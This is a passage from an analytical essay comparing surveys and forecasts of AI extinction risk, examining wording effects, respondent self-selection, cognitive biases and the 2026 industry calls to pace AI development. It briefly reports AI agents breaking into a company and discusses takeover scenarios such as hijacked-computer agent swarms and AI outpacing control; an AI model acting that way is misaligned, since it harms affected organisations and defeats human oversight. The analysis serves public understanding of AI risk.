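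| Leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | 59 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | about 30 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 80 | Same as the AI specialists | Median 0.38% |
| US adults, October 2025 | 1,770 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% say somewhat or very likely |
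| US adults, September 2026 | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have done too little to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have |

The table doesn't show whether the public is more worried about extinction than AI researchers are. The 53 percent is the share of Americans who chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely", not the probability they assign to extinction, and some people might call a 10 percent chance somewhat likely. The 73 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll includes people worried about fraud or job losses who have never thought about extinction. That poll also took place less than two weeks after Coxon resigned, and 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

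The questions put to researchers also differ. A future in which everyone is alive but machines make all the important decisions would count as severe disempowerment in AI Impacts' surveys, but not as extinction in the tournament. A safety researcher asked in 2021 could have included in their estimate a future in which humanity survives and does fairly well, if it fell far short of what was possible.

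### Where experts are calmer than the public

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on ordinary life. In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, found through AI conferences. According to Portfolio, 56 percent of the experts but only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. The gap was wider for AI's effect on how people do their jobs, which 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected to be positive. But similar shares of the two groups, 70 percent of experts and 66 percent of the public, were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

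*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), by Philipp Brauner and colleagues, reports a similar gap in Germany. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate 71 brief scenarios on subjects from health care to warfare. Both groups' average risk ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, but the experts saw less risk and more benefit. Risk had about a third as much weight as benefit in the experts' overall opinion of a scenario, compared with half as much in the public's.

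*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a related paper on the German public, found that people tended to rate scenarios they considered riskier as less beneficial. Psychologists who study the affect heuristic predict this pattern, but respondents may also have had ordinary reasons for it. Someone who opposes war, for example, could see using AI in warfare as both dangerous and useless.

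An expert can be optimistic about AI and still fear a catastrophe. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance that AI will make life much better and a 10 percent chance that it will kill everyone could tell Pew that its effect will be positive, and would also count among the 51 percent in AI Impacts' latest survey. In 2023, AI Impacts had 2,704 respondents divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of machines that surpass people at everything. They gave an average of 52 percent to the two good outcomes and 9 percent to the extremely bad one, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

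In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and found the same mixture of optimism and concern. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 percent expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity, but about 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. With so few respondents, chance alone could move either figure by nearly ten percentage points, and the volunteers may not be typical of the field.

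Extinction is not most experts' main worry, either. According to Portfolio, 83 percent of respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 percent of them. Random picks would have given each risk about 12.5 percent, so the experts were far from agreeing on a top concern.

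Extinction seems like even less of a concern when surveys ask open questions. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their main worry. The public seldom mentions it unprompted either. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, cites a survey in which about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch people included AI when they named threats in their own words. People can therefore call AI likely to destroy humanity when a pollster raises the idea, but rarely think of it otherwise. The 3 percent is also compatible with the 51 percent in AI Impacts' survey, because a researcher may give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist.

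### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts emailed almost 20,000 researchers for its December 2024 survey, and about 10 percent replied, compared with 15 percent in 2023. A reader of Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did.

A low response rate could change the results a great deal. If the 90 percent who didn't reply in 2024 were half as likely as those who did to give extinction at least a 10 percent chance, the true share would be about 28 percent instead of 51 percent. That would still be a lot of AI researchers, but the median estimate would fall below 10 percent.

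Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question stayed to the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. People with a special interest in the danger therefore can't have produced that figure. Only about 10 percent of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

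This is good evidence against the claim that worried activists distorted the 2023 median. It is weaker evidence that the median is accurate, because people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. A respondent with no settled opinion may write 5 percent because it sounds like a small number.

People who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk can give much higher estimates than AI researchers do. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, though the organizers had also changed the question slightly and offered ranges to choose from.

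### Percentages, odds and wording

How a question is asked can change the answers even more than who is asked. FRI asked members of the public about human extinction in two ways. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5 percent. When they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the odds format and how much from the examples, because FRI introduced both together.

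Neither figure can be called the public's real opinion. People who answer in percentages may stick to whole numbers from 1 to 99, which makes it awkward to express a chance of one in a million. Showing people examples of very rare events may push their estimates too low. A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI's announcement of the tournament results, asked whether experts' high estimates of AI risk might also depend on the format. That worry is reasonable for the many AI researchers who answer 1 or 5 percent. The format is a less plausible explanation for the 26 percent who gave at least a 25 percent chance in 2024, since anyone who wanted to express a small chance could have written 1 percent.

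Small changes in wording affect experts' estimates too. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions, one of which asked only about the next hundred years, and 10 percent for the third, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. But losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

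The researchers' predictions about progress also seem to depend on how the question is worded. In the December 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds on the automation of every occupation only by 2098, according to Portfolio. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is very hard to explain by anything except the wording.

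Critics have also objected to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that AI Impacts' framing of the question encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. The format effects make this objection plausible, but a survey that never mentioned extinction couldn't measure how likely researchers think it is.

Readers can also misunderstand a question that respondents understood. FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had developed as in a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that FRI first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. The expected share can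 easily differ from the probability. For example, an expert might see a 30 percent chance of rapid progress, and expect 70 percent of the panel to recognize it if it happens and 3 percent to claim it if it doesn't. That expert would predict an average share of about 23 percent.

In late spring 2026, FRI asked about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article relayed in Greek by Insider.gr, called FRI's surveys the best attempt it knew of to forecast such catastrophes. Bloomberg concluded that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the chance is still worryingly high.

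### Employer, sex and region

Views on AI also vary with employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more skeptical than staff at the leading companies that AI would soon improve itself explosively fast. We would expect the opposite if company employees were simply playing down the dangers of their product. But their employers also promise investors rapid progress, and the employees may know about results that outsiders haven't seen. Despite the disagreement, 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

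Pew also found that 60 percent of the experts it surveyed at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. So company researchers may both expect faster progress than academics do and trust companies more to manage it. These are separate judgments, and neither is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

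Researchers in industry and in universities seem to differ little in their estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median was at least 5 percent in both groups. Respondents from different conferences also gave similar answers, although some conferences focus on machine learning and others cover AI more broadly. But "industry" includes thousands of people who have nothing to do with the most powerful systems. The leading companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

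Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 63 percent of men but 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, women expected both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes less than men did. The two surveys suggest that women in the field are less enthusiastic about AI than men, but not that they are more afraid of extinction. Women in nuclear science, by contrast, saw more risk than their male colleagues.

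Women were also only about two-thirds as likely as men to reply to AI Impacts, but this hardly affects its overall results because women made up about a tenth of the researchers it contacted. If women's average estimate of the chance of extinction were 10 percentage points lower than men's, the overall average would fall by only about a third of a point if women had replied as often as men. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would raise the overall average.

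### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2025 FRI checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against events. Overall, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. For example, the specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025, and the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

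One surprise like this proves little, but both groups also underestimated how well AI would score on several standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. These errors are best understood as one large error about the speed of progress, not several independent ones, since faster progress than expected would raise all the scores at once.

In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, FRI wrote that recent test results suggested the median expert on its new panel was still substantially underestimating progress. The public expected less progress than the experts did on 71 percent of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio. The median expert thought generative AI, which produces text and images, would assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. If the experts' forecasts are too low, the public's are probably even further off.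 The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, whose forecasts have a commercial purpose but may turn out to be more accurate.

AI Impacts' researchers have revised their own predictions in the same direction. In 2016 they thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024 they had moved the date to 2042, 18 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, no matter when they make the forecast. The newer estimate fits that pattern, but the 2016 estimate does not. The revision shows that researchers came to think their earlier dates were too late, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right.

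Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. FRI found no clear relationship between how accurate participants had been on short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. An estimate of extinction risk from AI combines the probability that very capable AI will exist by 2100 with the probability that it will kill everyone if it does. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by putting the first at 50 percent and the second at 0.76 percent. Learning that very capable AI is certain to arrive would raise the total only to 0.76 percent, far below the AI specialists' 3 percent. Faster progress could also raise the second probability by leaving less time to make AI safe, but an AI's win in a mathematics contest is little evidence of how much.

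A later FRI project suggests that the second part is the main source of disagreement. The project brought together people worried about AI, mostly specialists, and skeptics, mostly superforecasters. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Yet after weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by then was 20 percent, while the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, discusses why their estimates are so far apart.

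Dividing these figures by 90 percent gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives: 22 percent for the worried group and 0.13 percent for the skeptics. The two groups were much closer on the next thousand years, when the worried group gave a chance of about 40 percent, and the skeptics about 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction or another drastic decline in humanity's condition. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI could do such harm and whether people would have time to prevent it, which no forecast that has come due so far tests directly.

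## Which group's estimates of AI catastrophe the findings would discredit

Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe well below 1 percent, while many AI safety researchers put it at 25 percent or more. Some critics dismiss the high estimates as the product of a known bias. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People overestimate the risk of hazards that are new and dreaded.
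2. An AI catastrophe is new and dreaded.
3. High estimates of its probability are therefore likely to be too high, and others should discount them.

### Andreessen's version of the argument

The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He thought myths such as Prometheus and Frankenstein encourage people to react to inventions with emotion instead of analysis.

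Andreessen also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. He borrowed a distinction from economics between "Baptists", who sincerely want a ban, and "bootleggers", who profit from it, as sellers of illegal alcohol did during Prohibition. He wrote that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". He suggested that some AI developers talk about danger to make their work seem important, and that concern about AI risk had become a cult.

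The first premise has two weaknesses. The League members and students in the Oregon study dreaded nuclear power and rated it very risky, but they did not overestimate how many people it kills in an ordinary year. The premise also rests mainly on studies of laypeople, while many of the warnings Andreessen criticized came from specialists. The Oregon experts' risk ratings were unrelated to dread.

Andreessen's history of moral panics comes from a group that collects examples of them, so it has the same weakness as the lists of false alarms in regulation.

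Andreessen conceded that a panic can exaggerate a legitimate concern, and that attacking people's motives is not enough. His main factual argument is that AI is just code that people own and control, with no more desire to kill anyone than a toaster has. If he is right, nobody needs a theory of bias to reject the high estimates. But in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI system would be dangerous, even without being conscious, if it had the ability to kill people and a goal that led it to do so. He adds that someone could give it such a goal deliberately.

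### Biases that lower estimates

Long before Andreessen's essay, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) that psychological biases could also make people underestimate the danger. One reason he gives is that people judge risks by what they remember, and nobody remembers a human extinction. He cites a 1962 study in which people living on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had experienced as the worst that could happen.

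People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will occur. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 52 percent. Someone who considers a few routes to an AI catastrophe and finds each one unlikely may therefore underestimate the total risk. Their estimate will also omit any routes they haven't thought of, as reactor analysts omitted tsunamis.

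But some of the biases Yudkowsky describes would make estimates too high. Extra detail can make a story more believable, although each added event makes the whole story less probable. At a forecasting conference, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, which can't be right. A detailed account of an AI takeover could mislead people in the same way. If the takeover requires seven steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence is 48 percent.

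Yudkowsky concluded that critics should find a factual error before they diagnose a psychological one, because anyone who knows enough biases can find one to fit any unwelcome claim. The advice is good, though it also suited him, since he worked at an institute concerned with the dangers of AI. He had once given a 90 percent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018, and later called that estimate "complete gibberish".

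In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that memorable hazards worry the public more than experts, but rare catastrophes worry experts more. He attributes the public's neglect of rare catastrophes partly to a lack of examples to remember, and partly to "mass numbing", the failure of concern to grow with the number of victims. Yudkowsky describes a similar effect in an experiment where people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and only $88 to save 200,000. But mass numbing affects how much people care, and someone who cares too little about extinction could still overestimate its probability.

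Wiener's account only partly fits AI. As he would predict, Americans rarely name AI as a threat unprompted. But films have given people an example to imagine, and many call a catastrophe likely once a pollster raises the possibility.

Bengio responds to critics who compare concern about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even the tiniest probability decisive. He points out that the median AI researcher put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5 percent, which is not tiny. This won't persuade anyone who thinks those researchers are biased, because it relies on the estimate in dispute.

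Bengio makes a stronger point about incentives. He argues that developers can easily convince themselves they will solve the safety problem in time, and that many people who want faster progress have money at stake. Andreessen is one of them, since AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Fortune, 2023). Anyone who distrusts a safety researcher's warning because of the researcher's salary has a similar reason to distrust Andreessen's reassurance because of his investments.

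### Expected errors in each group

Studies of earlier hazards suggest that different groups make different errors. In the table, "too high" and "too low" describe the error each finding would lead us to expect in a group's estimates of AI catastrophe. "Weak", "moderate" and "strong" describe the evidence for that expectation. "AI data" means that researchers have studied judgments about AI, and "analogy" means that the evidence comes only from other subjects.

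| Finding | Public | AI researchers | AI company staff | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Too high; weak; analogy | Little error; weak; analogy | Little error; weak; analogy | Too high; weak; analogy |
| Feeling about the technology | Too high among people who dislike AI, too low among those who like it; weak; AI data | Too low; weak; AI data | Too low; weak; analogy | Unclear; no data |
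| Responsibility for the hazard | Not applicable | Too low; weak; analogy | Too low; weak; analogy, with AI data partly against it | Too high; weak; analogy |
| Employer | Not applicable | Little error; weak; AI data | Either direction; weak; AI data | Too high; weak; analogy |
| Self-selection | Little error in representative polls; moderate; analogy | Too low from choice of field (weak; analogy), too high from choosing to answer surveys (weak; AI data) | Either direction; weak; analogy | Too high; moderate; AI data |
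| Overconfidence | Either direction; strong; analogy | Either direction; moderate; AI data | Either direction; moderate; analogy | Either direction; moderate; analogy |

The findings give more reason to suspect that AI researchers and company staff underestimate the risk of AI catastrophe than that they overestimate it. The opposite is true for safety researchers and for members of the public who dislike AI. But most of the evidence is weak, and much of it is about nuclear power and chemicals.

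Self-selection among safety researchers has the best support from AI data. People who choose to work on AI risk, or even to attend an event about it, give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. This doesn't show that their estimates are wrong. A doctor may specialize in a disease because she has studied it and concluded that her colleagues underestimate it. Her choice of specialty makes her opinion less surprising, and so less informative to someone who doesn't know her reasons, but it doesn't make those reasons worse.

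Andreessen's claim about salaries has less evidence behind it, because no study in the table followed people into or out of safety jobs. Even if people's estimates rose after they took such jobs, they might have learned things that justify a higher estimate.

Positive feelings about AI could make AI researchers' estimates too low. Yudkowsky, citing himself as an example, says he expected more benefit from AI than from biotechnology or nanotechnology and at first felt no anxiety about it. After studying all three in more detail, he still expected the most benefit from AI but also worried about it most. One person's memory of his own opinions is weak evidence, but he also cites a 2001 study of financial analysts. They expected unfamiliar stocks to be either safe and profitable or risky and unprofitable. Among familiar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to have higher returns, as economic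 theory predicts. So people may rely less on a general good or bad feeling when they know more about what they are judging.

Overconfidence is a particular problem for very low estimates, because a skeptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 is claiming to be very sure that it won't happen. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges they thought had a 98 percent chance of containing the answer to a factual question. Of 1,000 ranges, about 20 should have missed, but 426 did. In another study, people who gave odds of at least a million to one that they were right were wrong 10 percent of the time.

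Most disasters that people imagine never happen, so a very low estimate isn't always overconfident. Someone who gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to each of 1,000 disasters expects one of them to happen. The skeptic who treats an AI catastrophe as typical of these disasters needs a reason, and so does the safety researcher who treats it as an exception.

### The 2026 warnings and responsibility for the hazard

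Sjöberg found that nuclear specialists saw little risk in the hazards they were responsible for. If the same were true of AI, the leaders of AI companies should be among the least worried people in the field, but several of them have said publicly that they are worried. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* describes a statement that employees of leading AI companies released on July 28. The statement had 1,324 signatures by the time Willison wrote about it on his blog.

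*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) described the tools as a way to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

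Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the problem was real but warned that a badly implemented solution could make things worse, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk' before Altman's White House meet*. In September Amodei published a second essay, arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him within hours.

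These warnings count against the simplest version of the responsibility finding, that people who manage a hazard don't see it as dangerous. Google's head of AI safety may have signed the July statement as one of Sjöberg's "protectors", whose job is to warn people. But the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who work to make AI more capable, also signed.

A narrower version of the finding could still be true. The signers blamed competition between companies and countries, not carelessness by their own employers. A researcher may believe that the race is dangerous but that their own company is acting responsibly. To test this, someone could ask staff at each company to estimate the chance that its own systems will cause a catastrophe, and the chance that each rival's will. If every company's staff rated their own systems the safest, most of them would have to be wrong.

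The signatures are also weak evidence of what typical employees think. If 20,000 people were eligible to sign, the 1,324 signers would be less than 7 percent of them. Some of the others may have agreed but feared the consequences of signing, and some may never have seen the statement. None of the signers had to give a probability, so their views can't be compared directly with the estimates in the surveys.

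### Three readings of the warnings

The simplest explanation is that the signers are worried. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the statement shows many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. But as he also explained, its careful wording let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is, so the signatures alone don't show that anyone is terrified. The personal comments are better evidence of alarm.

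Saanya Ojha also rejects the idea that Amodei is trying to protect his market position. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, she cites his intellectual honesty and his willingness to take opposing arguments seriously, but a skilled marketer would try to give the same impression. Amodei's January essay is better evidence. It came months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so he can't have written it to limit the damage from that incident.

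A second explanation is that the warnings are marketing, since calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Trent argues that existential risk has been central to Anthropic's brand since its founding in 2021. Quartz wrote that one of Amodei's essays also reads as a "positioning statement". On this view, even his early warnings were marketing.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, approves of Amodei raising the alarm but points out that he has not delayed Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. This suggests that his concern has limits. He could still be sincere, because he may believe that the world is safer if a cautious company stays near the front of AI development, which requires a lot of money.

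The third explanation is that AI companies want regulation that favors them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording of the July statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Willison notes that Amodei had recently called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of someone else's model. This would protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

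Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on the rules. An expensive license for every new model would hurt small competitors most, while a limit on the most capable models would hurt the leaders most, because everyone else could catch up. The July statement is compatible with either rule, so it doesn't show which one the companies want. Karpf objects that the independent monitoring Amodei proposes would lack the legal penalties that make banking regulation effective. A company would give better evidence of its sincerity by asking for penalties large enough to hurt it.

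The companies gave up very little by making the July request. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* doubted that the government would respond, and argued that the best time to intervene was before the companies invested billions of dollars. But a futile request is also a poor way to obtain favorable regulation, so this criticism weakens the third explanation as well as the first.

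Amodei may believe his warnings, know that they help his company, and want rules that would hold back his rivals, all at once. Even if he is sincere, he may be wrong about the risk, just as the people who told Britons that beef was safe were wrong.

### How much a biased estimate is worth

A warning is weaker evidence if it comes from a group that mostly attracts worried people, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weaker. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk of AI catastrophe is high and a 90 percent chance that it is low, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then hear a high estimate from a member of such a group. If 90 percent of the group would give a high estimate when the risk is high, and 70 percent would when it is low, the estimate is 90/70, or 9/7, times as likely if the risk is high. Multiplying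 the odds by 9/7 gives 1 to 7, so the probability rises from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

| What the person hears | Chance of hearing it if the risk is high | Chance of hearing it if the risk is low | New probability that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate from the self-selected group | 90% | 70% | 12.5% |
| High estimate from a less selected group | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Reassurance from a group with the opposite bias | 70% | 90% | 8% |
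| Reassurance from a less selected group | 20% | 60% | 3.6% |

The self-selected group's warning raises the probability slightly, but by much less than the less selected group's warning does. If its members would give a high estimate whatever the truth was, the probability would stay at 10 percent. A warning would lower the probability only if people were more likely to give one when the risk is low than when it is high, which is hard to believe of safety researchers. Showing that a group is biased is therefore a reason to ignore most or all of its warning, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

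The third row shows the same discount for reassuring claims. An investor in AI start-ups who says that the danger is negligible might well say so even if it were false, so the statement lowers the probability only from 10 to about 8 percent.

The calculation assumes that the initial 10 percent didn't come from the biased group. Suppose someone started at 2 percent, then heard a safety researcher's high estimate, which they considered five times as likely if the risk was high as if it was low. Their estimate would rise to about 9 percent. If they later learned about the selection and replaced the factor of five with 9/7, it would fall to 2.6 percent. Evidence of bias can therefore greatly lower the estimate of someone who relied on the biased testimony, but not below where they started.

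Counting the people who hold a view can also exaggerate the evidence for it. If ten members of the self-selected group gave high estimates for independent reasons, the probability would rise from 10 to 58 percent. But if they had all read the same books and joined for the same reasons, their ten estimates might provide little more evidence than one. The same applies to ten investors who all expect to profit from AI.

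Nobody knows the real values of percentages such as 90 and 70. A critic who thinks the self-selected group would give high estimates 89 percent of the time even if the risk were low could reasonably ignore its estimates. To learn more, the critic would have to examine the group's arguments, which the appeal to bias was supposed to make unnecessary.

### No deaths to count

The Oregon researchers could compare laypeople's answers with technical estimates of deaths. No such estimate exists for AI catastrophe, so nobody can use one to show that safety researchers overestimate the risk or that AI researchers underestimate it. The errors in the table of findings are predictions and could all be wrong.

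Human psychology may work the same way for every hazard, in which case a bias found in judgments about chemicals should also affect judgments about AI. But that wouldn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI. The League members in the Oregon study overestimated deaths from vaccinations, which they considered fairly safe, but not from nuclear power.

The lack of a past catastrophe is little reassurance. Anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, even if the risk of extinction had been high. AI systems that can do most of what people do would also be new, so a safe record with weaker systems is weak evidence about how safe they would be.

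Andreessen complained that people who fear AI can't say what would prove them wrong. That is a fair objection to a bare estimate of extinction by 2100, but it applies equally to a confident denial. Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. Trent reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warnings will deserve more weight if this happens by September 2027, though if it doesn't, he can still say that it could have happened.

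Such warnings would be easier to judge if they included a probability. If someone gave each of ten independent disasters a 50 percent chance and none occurred, that result would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance under well-calibrated forecasts. A forecaster who did well on this test might still be wrong about extinction.
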